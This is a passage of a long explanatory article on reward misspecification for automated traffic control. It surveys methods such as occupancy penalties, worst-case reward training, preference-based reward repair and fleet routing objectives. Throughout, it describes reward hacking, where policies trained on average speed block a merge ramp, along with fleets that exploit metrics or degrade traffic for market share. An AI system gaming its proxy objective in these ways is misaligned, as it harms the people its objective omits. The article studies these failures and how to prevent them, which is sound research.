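A penalty on occupancy detects the difference. If the only situations are "stopped on the ramp" and "everything else", χ² is 21 and its square root is 4.6. With *r* = 0.9, the trained policy would have to raise average speed by more than 2.0 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any improvement.

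The choice of chi-squared also matters because the more usual measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows slowly as a situation becomes less familiar. If the human-like driver in the example spent a hundredth as much time stopped on the ramp, √χ² would rise from 4.6 to 47, but KL divergence would rise only from 2.5 to 6.5.

Nobody can calculate these frequencies exactly for continuous traffic, so the algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), estimates them with a second neural network. This network, a discriminator, learns to distinguish the trained policy's moments from the reference policy's. Its output approximates the logarithm of how many times more common each moment is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. Each round of training runs both policies, updates the discriminator, subtracts a penalty from the reward at each unfamiliar moment, and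 updates the trained policy with PPO.

### How well the penalty worked on the merge

On the merge, human-like driving had scored −2.28 thousand on the true objective, and training on that objective −0.93. With a penalty added to the average-speed reward, the median scores over five training runs were:

| What the penalty compares | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | −1.29 | −1.33 |
| States | −2.18 | −1.34 |
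| States and actions together | −1.15 | −1.25 |

The best version covered 84% of the distance between human-like driving and training on the true objective, although its reward was still average speed.

The traffic results only modestly support the argument for comparing states. Penalising action differences worked nearly as well as the best version, and penalising states alone with chi-squared barely improved on the reference policy. That may be because the true objective includes acceleration, which is an action, and the theory covers a states-only penalty only if the reward doesn't depend on actions. The states-only KL result has a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one run must have failed badly. A simulation of insulin dosing provides stronger evidence, because action penalties didn't improve on the reference policy there, while the state-and-action penalty improved on it by about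 a third.

All these scores use the best penalty strength, which the researchers picked by looking at the true objective. A designer who could do that wouldn't need a proxy. But the formula for λ gives a way to choose without it. The table shows how the state-and-action version performed at several strengths, and the correlation for which the formula would recommend each one, using the study's value for σ_R̃ of 0.0002:

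| Strength λ | Correlation it corresponds to | Median true reward (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | −54.35 |
| 0.00002 | 0.995 | −1.35 |
| 0.00004 | 0.98 | −1.15 |
| 0.0001 | 0.87 | −1.38 |
| 0.0002 | 0 | −1.85 |

A designer who assumed any of the three lower correlations would have beaten human-like driving. Assuming 0.999 would have blocked the ramp again. At 0.995 the standard deviation was 30, so some runs failed there too. On this road, overestimating the correlation does far more harm than underestimating it.

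### Planning for the least favourable reward

ORPO still trains on one particular proxy. Liu and colleagues instead consider every reward that has a correlation of *r* with the proxy under the reference policy, and train for whichever of them suits the policy least:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{R\,\in\,\mathcal R_r} J(\pi,R)$$

Any such reward, once standardised, can be written as

$$R = r\,\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;U$$

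where *U* has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and is uncorrelated with the proxy in the reference policy's driving. *U* stands for everything the designer left out. It might be the waiting time on the ramp, or something nobody has thought of. The least favourable *U* is low wherever the trained policy spends more time than the reference policy did, after allowing for what the proxy already explains. Substituting it turns the two-sided problem into an ordinary one:

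$$\max_\pi\;\; r\,z-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-z^2}$$

where *z* is the policy's average standardised proxy reward.

This expression and the ORPO bound are positive under the same condition, that *z*² exceeds (1 − *r*²)χ². So the two theories guarantee an improvement for the same policies and differ only in how they rank them. At a low correlation, the worst-case method is much more conservative. With *r* = 0.3, its penalty has 3.2 times the weight of the proxy, compared with 0.95 times in ORPO.

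Liu and colleagues also trained the discriminator more thoroughly, because ORPO's version had not learned enough to recognise all the situations that the reference policy never reaches. To separate the two changes, they tested ORPO with the better discriminator as well. These are the traffic results, on a different scale from the earlier scores:

| Policy | True objective | Proxy (average-speed reward) |
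|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving | −1,004 | 1,474 |
| ORPO | −666 | 1,543 |
| ORPO, better discriminator | −799 | 1,501 |
| Worst-case method | −750 | 1,547 |
| Worst-case method, linear version | −675 | 1,522 |

All four trained policies beat human-like driving on both measures, and ORPO did best on the true objective. The comparison somewhat favours ORPO because its penalty strength was again chosen using the true objective. For their own method, Liu and colleagues chose *r* = 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case score, which a designer could calculate without knowing the true objective.

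The worst-case method did much better than ORPO on the measure it was built for, with a worst-case score of −268 compared with about −51,000 at an assumed correlation of 0.3. But these scores are in standard deviations relative to the reference policy, which scores zero. A score of −268 means that the new policy would be far worse than human-like driving under some reward consistent with the assumptions. By this measure alone, a city should keep the human-like policy, even though the new one was 25% closer to zero on the true objective.

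The method was also sensitive to the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced policies that beat human-like driving on the true objective. Policies trained with the other seven values scored between −1,034 and −1,428. ORPO, with penalty strengths matched to the same nine correlations, beat human-like driving at seven of them.

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at very low correlations to excessive caution. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the objective, because the most cautious choice is to keep the reference policy, which would have scored −1,004. At a correlation of 0.1, the trained policy scored −1,428, and its worst-case score was about −34,000, although a worst-case score of zero was achievable. Training probably failed to maximise the objective, as it did with Cui and colleagues' outflow reward on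 I-696.

To estimate *r*, Liu and colleagues suggest recording both the proxy and the true objective on a sample of the reference policy's driving, calculating a confidence interval for their correlation, and using its lower end. For example, a measured correlation of 0.9 in 100 independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 0.85 to 0.93. Ordinary traffic could supply the samples, but moments from the same rush hour aren't independent, so a city would need more than 100 to get an interval that narrow.

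The linear version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the gap to the car ahead, with unknown weights. This rules out bizarre rewards. It also shows the designer which weights would make the policy perform worst, and therefore which parts of the proxy to improve. But its worst-case performance declined when Liu and colleagues evaluated it using quantities missing from its training, such as commute time. Leaving out commute time caused the trouble at the ramp, so the linear version protects against such failures only if the designer has already listed the right quantities.

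### Correcting the reward from comparisons

All of these methods leave the faulty reward as it is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to repair it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, treats the true reward as the proxy plus a correction *g*, which a neural network learns from someone's choices between pairs of simulated runs. It repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current version of the reward.
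2. Run this policy and a reference policy.
3. Ask which run is better, for pairs with one run from each policy.
4. Update the correction to fit all the answers so far.

The method assumes that people usually prefer the run with the higher total reward but sometimes choose the other. The probability of preferring run 1 to run 2 is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the totals. In the worked example of the merge, average speed was 25 m/s with the ramp blocked and 22 m/s with ordinary merging. Taking those figures as the totals, the uncorrected reward implies only a 5% chance that someone would prefer the merging. If they do prefer it, the correction has to change the order. Subtracting 6 from the blocked run would raise the chance to 95%, and so would adding 6 to the merging run.

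The answers alone can't determine which change to make, so the method adds two penalties to the usual measure of fit:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{fit}}+\lambda_1\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy was right}}\left[g_1^2+g_2^2\right]+\lambda_2\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy was wrong}}\left[g_{\text{preferred}}^2\right]$$

Here *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the total corrections to the two runs. The first penalty discourages changes where the proxy already ranked the pair correctly. The second discourages changes to the preferred run, so the correction mostly lowers the reward for the other run. Without these penalties, the repaired reward gave too much credit to the reference policy's mediocre actions simply because they appeared in the preferred runs. Both penalties fade during training, in case the proxy's faults are of a different kind.

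On the merge, the repaired reward produced policies that beat the reference policy. But traffic was the only one of the four settings where the method did not beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin. After two updates, it did about as well in traffic as a method that learned the whole reward from comparisons, without starting from a proxy. A rival repair method could also match it there when given the same two penalties. The benefit of repairing the average-speed reward rather than discarding it is therefore unproven for traffic.

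The method did have an advantage in stability. The alternatives often got worse for a while as more answers came in, and a designer who can't measure the true objective wouldn't know when to stop. Training for longer on the repaired traffic reward gave equal or better results, whereas Pan and colleagues' faulty reward led to worse driving as policies got better at maximising it. (In the insulin simulation, longer training on the repaired reward eventually did harm.)

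Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free answers and comparisons that cover every run either policy could produce, and neither assumption would hold on a real road.

A program, rather than people, generated the experiment's answers from the true objective, with some random errors, so the answers always counted the ramp drivers' time. A person watching a video of the main road might well prefer the run with the blocked ramp. For the repair to work, the judge has to be shown everyone the policy affects. Otherwise the judgment can leave some of them out, as a speed figure for the motorway alone does.

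### Describing good traffic in words

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a way to build a reward from comparisons without first training a policy and letting it drive badly in simulation. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they turn a description of the task into a short list of measurable quantities. The method then generates pairs of outcomes by picking random totals for these quantities, for example a high average speed with much hard braking against a lower speed with little. The outcomes in each pair differ in at most two quantities, to make them easier to compare. A person or a language model says which outcome is better, and the answers determine the weights in the final reward.

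This approach could in principle expose the ramp problem before any car moves. If asked, most people would probably choose slightly slower traffic with nobody stuck over fast traffic with one car stuck for the whole run. But that choice can come up only if the list includes waiting time, and the list can include only quantities that a program can calculate from the policy's observations.

One of the written traffic descriptions in the study makes the collective speed of all cars the top priority. Under this description, an automated car may "wait a moment on the ramp" if that prevents a highway jam, and slowing one car is right if it lets ten others keep moving fast. Its goals also include everyone reaching their destination sooner and no cars being stuck.

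This description expresses what people want better than the average-speed reward that Pan and colleagues found faulty. Both allow a car to wait for the benefit of others, but only the description limits the wait to "a moment". It doesn't give a number, but a reader would understand that the car shouldn't wait for the rest of the simulation.

The study doesn't test whether the method preserves that meaning. A language model wrote the description from a summary of a reward that is exactly the average speed of all vehicles, and the experiment treats that reward as the ground truth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored each method by how closely its reward ranked 500 simulated runs in the same order as the ground truth, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse. They compared their method with asking a language model to write the reward directly. The "detailed" descriptions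 in the table came from a model that had read the target reward's code:

| Target reward | Description | Model writes the reward | Model answers comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | Realistic | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average speed | Detailed | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Speed, following distance and smoothness | Realistic | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Speed, following distance and smoothness | Detailed | 0.17 | 0.20 |

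The high scores in the first two rows show that both methods can reproduce average speed, the reward that leads to blocked ramps. A method that penalised long waits, in keeping with "a moment", could have scored lower. The runs came from successive stages of training on the target reward, so the later ones may well include blocked ramps, and average speed would rank those runs near the top. A language model given no description of the goal still scored 0.67, so average speed seems close to such a model's default reward.

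In the lower two rows, the target combines a speed term like the one in the original Flow reward with penalties for following too closely and for harsh acceleration. Neither method came close to this target, even with the detailed description, which explains how to trade the terms off. But in the insulin simulation, the comparison method scored at least 0.84 with all four descriptions. A designer who wants several things from traffic at once therefore can't yet rely on a written description to balance them. Neither traffic target includes commute time, and the researchers didn't train any cars on the resulting rewards, so the study has no results on driving.

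### What staying close to human driving rules out

The main objection to using human driving as a reference is that it may rule out the driving that makes automated cars useful. Drivers in the Intelligent Driver Model keep about 15 m from the car ahead in steady traffic at 30 km/h, but a car that smooths a stop-and-go wave may have to let that gap vary by 80 m. Human-like drivers rarely park on the ramp or leave a long gap, so a penalty based on rarity treats the two alike.

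The mathematics supports the objection. If a policy reaches a situation that the reference policy never reaches, χ² is infinite and the bound can't show that the policy is an improvement, no matter how much everyone gains. *Correlated Proxies* acknowledges this and also constructs a case in which a better policy reaches only situations that the reference policy reaches, but the bound still can't rise above zero.

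The best ORPO policy covered 84% of the distance to the policy trained on the true objective, which suggests that the penalty left plenty of room for improvement in practice. But the policy trained on the true objective may not be a reliable upper limit, because it also began as an imitation of human driving and its training may have missed an unusual strategy that would have done better.

Another reply is to choose a different reference, since the theory doesn't require a human one. A designer could use a hand-written rule for damping traffic waves, such as the one Stern and colleagues tested on the ring road. Long gaps would then count as familiar, while parking on a ramp would not. This works only if someone already knows what useful unusual driving looks like.

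Reward repair avoids the problem more directly, because it uses the reference policy for comparison without keeping the trained policy close to it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was an untrained network acting at random. A policy could therefore leave gaps that no human would leave, and lose reward only if the judge rated the result poorly. The method needs reliable judgements, which the experiment got from a formula.

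The merge results can't settle the disagreement, because every traffic result here comes from Pan and colleagues' simulated road or a close variant of it, with human drivers who follow a formula. The papers test different algorithms, but they don't provide independent evidence about traffic. A ring road would be a better test of the objection, because one automated car is known to remove the waves there by driving differently from the others. If a policy kept close to human driving could still remove them, the objection would be much weaker.

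## Whose trips and which effects the objective should cover, 2021 to 2026

The remedies tested on the merge all assume that someone has already decided what the true objective includes. In those tests, it covered only the vehicles on a short stretch of simulated road. A real fleet of automated cars also affects people on other streets, at bus stops and in the houses beside the road, and someone has to decide which of those effects the objective should include.

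### Eight checks on a driving reward

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training a car to drive by reinforcement learning. They studied ten of these in detail, mostly by writing to their authors, and developed eight checks for a reward. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

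| Check | What it looks for | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Points for a way of driving and not for its results | 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | A higher score for a trip that everyone agrees is worse | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Acceptance of more danger than people accept | All 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Repeated bad behaviour that earns points | A racing car that always kept to the centre of the track |
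| Missing quantities | Outcomes that people care about but the reward omits | Passenger comfort |
| Double counting | Two terms that measure the same harm | Collisions and repair bills |
| Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the car drives well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 papers |

The second and third checks need only arithmetic. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 4 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway through a 10 km trip scores 5 − 4 = 1 point, which is more than the 0 points it would score by staying parked.

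Raising the penalty to 10 puts the two in the right order, because the crash now scores −5. To see how much risk the reward still accepts, let *p* be the probability of finishing the trip at which driving and staying parked score the same on average:

$$10p - 5(1-p) = 0$$

This gives *p* = 1/3, so the reward favours driving as long as the car finishes more than one trip in three. At exactly one in three, the car crashes once every 10 km. With a reward of this form, the tolerated distance between crashes equals the penalty divided by the points per kilometre. At one point per kilometre, a tolerated distance of a million kilometres would require a penalty of a million points.

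None of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could test this way demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by the standards of real roads.)

Such low penalties are practical because, with a high penalty for crashing, a policy that can't yet drive correctly learns not to move and never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty to its proper value as the driving gets better.

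The papers date from 2020 or earlier and describe research projects, so they provide little information about the cars companies now sell or operate. They do show how easily a bad reward can be adopted when nobody works out which outcomes it scores highest. The average-speed reward for the merge would have failed the second check before any training, because it can score a blocked ramp above ordinary merging.

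But a designer has to think to compare those two runs. The fifth check helps because it requires the designer to look for what the reward leaves out. Knox and colleagues' list of what matters in driving includes progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience. It also includes effects on everyone outside the vehicle, a category that covers several quantities.

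Even progress, the first item, is hard to define. If it means the share of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although Knox and colleagues prefer the second.

### Choosing which effects to model

Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, argues that choosing which outside effects to model is part of designing a fleet. An operator that plans routes for thousands of cars changes how quickly people can reach shops, schools and jobs, even if its software doesn't model any of them. Gilbert calls the choice of what to model "sociotechnical specification."

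He sorts the effects into six categories: physical and economic mobility, the environment, the needs of local communities, infrastructure, commerce, and traffic laws. For each category, he looks for one measure of the immediate effect and another of the effect as people adapt. For instance, a faster route to the suburbs saves time at first but later changes where people choose to live.

Some effects are much easier to include in the objective than others. In *Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of a paper he wrote with four colleagues, Gilbert (2022) separates problems that engineers can already work on from those that need more justification and those that society has not agreed how to define. Engineers can write a formula for exhaust near a road, but the harm from mining cobalt for car batteries is partly a political and legal question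 about supply chains.

His measure of access to healthy food shows what a formula might look like. For a home *h* and a routing algorithm *A*, let *t* be the travel time to the nearest shop of each kind, and let *k* be the extra time that a shopper will accept to get better food:

$$F_A(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t_A(h,\text{good})-t_A(h,\text{bad})<k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A score of 1 means that the household will choose the good food, so the fleet does better as more homes score 1.

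Suppose a family lives 15 minutes from a supermarket and 5 minutes from a burger restaurant, and will accept up to 8 extra minutes to reach the supermarket. The difference is 10 minutes, so the home scores 0. The fleet can raise the score to 1 either by cutting the supermarket trip to 12 minutes or by lengthening the restaurant trip to 8 minutes.

Gilbert acknowledges that a system could raise the score by "making it very difficult to get to unhealthy food options". He expects some people to find that paternalistic, but doesn't think that objection is a good enough reason to abandon the idea. He thinks designers should instead build the system so it can adapt to what the people affected want.

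This loophole is easy to close by rewarding shorter trips to good food and leaving other trips out of the formula. The fleet would then gain nothing directly by delaying people on their way to a burger. But it could still delay them as a side effect of giving supermarket trips priority, because the formula would no longer include their time.

### Whether a crude measure is better than none

Gilbert claims that using a simplistic proxy for an outside effect is better than ignoring the effect. He compares the proxies to the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and standard of living. The index is imperfect, but it helped turn development economists away from a narrow focus on national income.

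The comparison leaves out an important difference between the Human Development Index, which people use to compare countries and argue about policy, and a traffic objective, which an algorithm would pursue by adjusting millions of journeys every day.

Gilbert's measures give mixed support for his claim. His pollution measure adds a penalty per second for each person near a car, and this penalty falls with the square of the person's distance from the exhaust pipe. If 100 people are 10 m from a busy street, the penalty there is 100/10² = 1 per second. On a detour with 10 people at the same distance, it is 0.1 per second. A fleet that minimises the total penalty will take the detour even if it lasts five times as long, because the total is still half as large.

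That lowers total exposure, so the crude measure is better than nothing for the effect it was meant to capture. But the car may burn five times as much fuel, and each of the ten people on the detour is exposed five times as much as each person on the busy street would have been.

His measure of CO₂ is easier to abuse. It accounts for induced demand by including only the rides that people still want once they know the price and the travel time:

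$$u(r)\;\ge\;\alpha\, t_A(r)+f_A(r)$$

Here *u* is what ride *r* is worth to the passenger, *t* is how long it takes, α is the value of the passenger's time and *f* is the fare. Emissions are then proportional to the total length of those rides. A fleet trained only to reduce emissions could offer slow, expensive rides until people stopped travelling. A fleet that ignored CO₂ would have no such incentive.

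Road wear is the clearest counterexample, and it comes from Gilbert himself. Suppose each trip takes the road in the best condition, for the comfort of the passengers. The wear then spreads evenly, all the roads wear out together, and the city has to close them for repair at the same time. A fleet that ignored road quality and always used the shortest road would wear that one out first, which would leave the others open during the repairs. Gilbert's answer is to simulate the long run, including the repairs. (His formula also has its sign reversed. It makes the cost of using a road rise with the road's quality, so a fleet that minimised the cost would seek out potholes.)

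The merge gives experimental evidence against Gilbert's claim, at least in simulation. Policies trained on average speed did far worse there than policies that imitated human drivers and had no proxy to maximise. The claim is much more convincing for a measure that people look at than for one that a fleet is trained on, because a person who sees the food score rise can ask why and find out that the trip to the restaurant has become slower.

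### Keeping a public record of the reward

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that separates what a system is trained to maximise from what officials only monitor. A Reward Report states the training objective, who chose it and why. It lists the oversight metrics, which the reward doesn't include, and logs every change after the system goes into use.

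In the hypothetical traffic example, California's transport department, Caltrans, uses a learned policy to smooth traffic where State Route 24 meets Telegraph Avenue, on the border of Oakland and Berkeley. The policy recommends lanes and accelerations to enrolled automated cars. Its reward is close to the original Flow reward, with a desired speed of 25 m/s and a penalty when a car follows less than one second behind another. The oversight metrics include the number of vehicles leaving per hour and the average and longest times that vehicles spend on the stretch.

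The longest time would expose a car stranded on a ramp, which the reward might not. The invented log describes a different failure:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 October 2020 | The designers write the first report, based on simulation. |
| 1 January 2021 | The system goes into use. Caltrans, Oakland and Berkeley agree to review it about every six weeks. |
| 14 February 2021 | Results are worse than the simulation predicted, so the designers lengthen the stretch from 500 m to 800 m and retrain the policy. |
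| 1 April 2021 | Caltrans reports that the system holds back diesel vehicles. Officials start to monitor diesel traffic but leave the reward alone. |
| 15 May 2021 | Officials note that diesel throughput and diesel congestion at the exit have both fallen significantly. They change nothing. |
| 12 June 2021 | After complaints about diesel vehicles on residential streets near Emeryville, the cities call an emergency meeting and agree to set up a task force. |

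The May entry is the most instructive. Its figure for diesel congestion falls whether lorries get through faster or go somewhere else. Every metric stopped at the edge of the controlled stretch, so none included the streets where the lorries had gone. The oversight metrics had the same error of scope as the reward.

The residents found the problem ten weeks after Caltrans first mentioned diesel vehicles. Officials could then use the log to connect the complaints with the April entry. Emeryville was not part of the regular meetings between Caltrans, Oakland and Berkeley.

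Gilbert and colleagues invented both the failure and its discovery, so the example illustrates the method but does not test it. They also chose a failure that people notice, since residents can hear and smell lorries outside their homes. Drivers whose commutes become 1% longer are unlikely to complain.

### What a selfish fleet does to other drivers

Small delays of that kind appear in simulations of how automated cars choose routes. *RouteRL* (2025) describes software that combines a traffic simulator, a model of how people choose routes, and reinforcement learning for automated cars. On each simulated day, every driver picks a route to the same destination. Once the human drivers' choices have settled, the researchers replace some of the drivers with automated cars, which learn from their own trips.

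The software lets a researcher choose whose time matters. According to the documentation from the Coexistence project, which develops it, the reward for each automated car depends on four travel times. Written as a cost for the car to minimise, it is

$$\varphi_1 T_{\text{own}}+\varphi_2 T_{\text{group}}+\varphi_3 T_{\text{other}}+\varphi_4 T_{\text{all}}$$

The objective assigns weights to the car's own travel time and to the average travel times of automated cars, human drivers and everyone. A negative weight means the car tries to make that time longer.

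Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, tried six sets of weights on the street network of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. They simulated 1,200 drivers and turned 377 of them into automated cars. The results are averages over three runs, and a negative figure means that trips took longer than before:

| Fleet | Weights (own, group, other, all) | Time saved by automated cars | Time saved by human drivers | Time saved by everyone |
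|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4.57% | −0.70% | 0.96% |
| Collaborative | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 4.28% | −0.71% | 0.86% |
| Competitive | 2, 0, −1, 0 | 4.59% | −0.75% | 0.93% |
| Social | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 4.21% | −0.66% | 0.87% |
| Altruistic | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −23.06% | 0.27% | −7.06% |
| Malicious | 0, 0, −1, 0 | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

The selfish cars gained at the expense of human drivers, though total travel time still fell. Trips in Csömör take between 40 seconds and a little over three minutes on empty roads, so the human drivers' average loss of 0.7% is probably only a second or two. Drivers on some routes lost more, and others gained.

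The first four fleets had quite different objectives but produced almost the same traffic. Cars meant to benefit everyone harmed human drivers nearly as much as cars meant to slow them down, so a regulator would have learned little about a fleet's effect on traffic from reading its reward.

The altruistic fleet made everyone's trips take 7% longer, although its reward was based only on everyone's average travel time. The reward was the same as the goal and the policies scored badly on it, so this wasn't reward hacking. The policies probably did badly because each car's effect on the reward was too small to detect. The average covered traffic within five minutes either side of a car's departure, or about 200 drivers. A car that cut its own trip by a minute would therefore improve its reward by only 0.3 seconds, and the effects of other cars' choices could easily hide that.

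### Charging each car for the delay it causes

A better reward would isolate what one car does to everyone else. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025) added such a term to the selfish reward, and in October 2026 Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, tested one on larger networks. After each simulated day, they ran the same day again without car *i* and measured how much time the other drivers saved. This is the car's marginal cost:

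$$m_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\left(e_j^{\text{with } i}-e_j^{\text{without } i}\right),\qquad r_i=-e_i-\beta\, m_i$$

Here *e* is a driver's travel time and β is the weight on other people's delay. The term serves the same purpose as the toll that fixes Braess's paradox.

In theory, the weight on the car's marginal cost should be 1. The car's own travel time plus its marginal cost then equals everyone's total travel time minus what the total would be without the car. The car's route can't change what the total would be without it, so any route that improves the car's reward must also reduce everyone's total travel time.

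In the simulation, a much lower weight worked better. These are the results for 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt, Germany, with 40% of them automated:

| Weight β | Time saved by human drivers | Time saved by automated cars | Time saved by everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | −1.66% | 3.74% | 0.50% |
| 0.1 | −1.06% | 3.79% | 0.88% |
| 0.2 | about −1.0% | about 2.5% | about 0.4% |

A weight of 0.1 removed a little over a third of the harm to human drivers. Doubling the weight to 0.2 helped them only slightly more and left the automated cars much worse off, so traffic overall was no better than with a selfish fleet. A weight of 0.5 was worse still. In Provins, a French town, overall travel times also worsened at the theoretically correct weight of 1.

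Psarou and colleagues don't establish why. The marginal cost may be noisy, because removing one car changes a thousand other simulated trips by small, partly accidental amounts. A larger weight would then add more of that noise to the reward. The theory also assumes that the other cars keep to their routes, but here hundreds of them were learning at the same time.

The researchers emphasise that the fleet did better with the weight at 0.1. But the gain was only 0.05 percentage points, and the fleet's results varied by about 0.7 points between runs, so a company would be unlikely to adopt the term for its own benefit. Calculating marginal costs for the whole fleet took more than four million extra simulations, so the researchers also tried applying the term to only the most influential tenth of the automated cars. Passengers in those cars might also object, because their cars were 0.18% slower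 than before automation, while the selfish ones were 4.21% faster.

The human drivers in these runs could not adapt because their habits were fixed when the automated cars arrived. In Csömör, human drivers could adapt, but a selfish fleet still left them slightly worse off.

### How the size and aims of the fleet matter

Selfish routing by automated cars can slow human drivers or save them time, depending on the size of the fleet. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs*, simulated 1,000 drivers choosing between two routes, with a central operator directing the automated cars. People choose imperfectly, so one route can stay a little faster than the other. A small selfish fleet sends all its cars down the faster route, which slows the people already there. A large fleet would congest that route for its own cars, so it spreads them across both routes, and both groups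 save time, the human drivers more than the fleet.

In simulation, a fleet that minimised everyone's total travel time reached the system optimum once it was big enough, but individual travel times became more unequal. The roads were easiest to exploit when they were not very congested. Jamróz and colleagues conclude that some regulation may become indispensable.

All these fleets have objectives based on some kind of travel time, but a company might care more about how many customers it has. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, analyse a fleet operator that tries to get as many drivers as possible to hand over control. The operator can often win everyone over by sending cars where people would have driven anyway if drivers all feel the same about automated cars, but if they differ, its best strategy can be to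 make traffic unpredictable.

As an invented example, suppose the operator crowds one of two roads each day, choosing at random so that independent drivers can't learn to avoid it. The trip takes 30 minutes on the crowded road and 12 on the other. Independent drivers don't know which road is crowded when they set off, so they average 21 minutes and are often late. The operator does know, so it can win over a driver who dislikes automated cars by always using the quick road. It can send an enthusiast down the crowded one. If the enthusiast finds an automated ride only two thirds as tiresome as driving, the 30-minute ride feels like 20 minutes of driving, which is still better than the 21 minutes that independent drivers average.

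Nobody has seen a fleet do this. The model has a single origin and destination, and it assumes drivers can join or leave the fleet by pressing a button. Still, its result is a reason not to treat a fleet's popularity as evidence of good traffic, since people in the model join partly because the fleet has made independent driving worse.

### Robotaxis and what regulators count

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, already affect other road users in ways that a passenger's trip time doesn't measure. They travel empty between trips and sometimes stop in a lane, blocking the vehicles behind. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours. City officials had objected that stopped cars were obstructing firefighters, while the companies defended their safety record.

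These vehicles are not known to be trained on a traffic-flow reward, so a blocked street is evidence that the designers left out an effect or handled it badly. It doesn't show that the behavior resulted from a loophole in a measure of traffic, as it did with the simulated cars on the ramp.

Whether empty driving looks like a problem depends on the measure. Suppose a robotaxi carries someone 6 km and then drives 4 km empty to its next passenger. The first passenger's trip time excludes the empty leg. Vehicle throughput counts the empty car as one more vehicle served. Person throughput leaves out both the empty car and the road space it uses. Vehicle miles travelled includes the full 10 km.

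The official figures that Knox and colleagues describe are mainly about safety. California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. The department also required a report of each collision, and people sometimes use these reports to calculate miles per collision. Gilbert also describes crash and disengagement reports to state and federal regulators.

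A robotaxi that blocks a traffic lane for an hour may add nothing to the count of collisions or human takeovers. Miles per collision and miles per takeover also improve when cars drive more easy miles. A company could raise its miles per collision by sending empty cars around quiet streets at night, which would make its record look safer while adding to traffic.

Knox and colleagues make a related criticism, that miles per disengagement ignores how difficult the driving was. The two figures can also move in opposite directions, because a cautious safety driver takes over more often and prevents some collisions. Together they give a somewhat better picture of safety. Neither includes delays to buses, fire engines, or drivers on streets the fleet has started to use.

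Gilbert would divide the work of adding such measures among three groups. Vehicle designers would decide what the model represents, transport planners would decide what feedback the system needs from the city, and a public utilities commission would regulate the service over time.

### Company discretion or public targets

The best argument for leaving the reward to companies is that outsiders could easily choose a worse one. In simulations of Csömör, cars rewarded for minimising everyone's travel time made it 7% longer, while selfish cars made it 1% shorter. A city that had required the first reward by law would have harmed the people it was trying to protect. Companies also have the data and the simulators, and they can retrain a policy in weeks. Selfish fleets harmed human drivers by at most a couple of per cent in these simulations, so waiting for better evidence may do little harm.

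This is a good reason not to write rewards into law, but it doesn't follow that companies should also choose the goal. Most of the people a fleet delays aren't its customers, so they can't switch to a competitor. If Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling are right, a company may even gain customers by delaying them. Gilbert thinks companies shouldn't dictate public policy alone, and that fleets will probably have to become public utilities or answer to public officials.

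Public officials have also used bad measures, such as level of service. They can at least be held accountable to people outside the fleet, although in the hypothetical example, residents near Emeryville had to complain before anyone noticed them.

A regulator could let the company choose the reward and limit the result instead, for example by requiring that other drivers' trips take no more than 1% longer. The effect would be hard to measure, because a 1.7% increase on a 20-minute trip is about 20 seconds, far less than ordinary day-to-day variation, and nobody can rerun a real day without the fleet. The city would need something like the Twin Cities experiment, with the fleet's routing switched off for several weeks and then on again. Otherwise it would have to use a simulation, preferably one that the company doesn't control.

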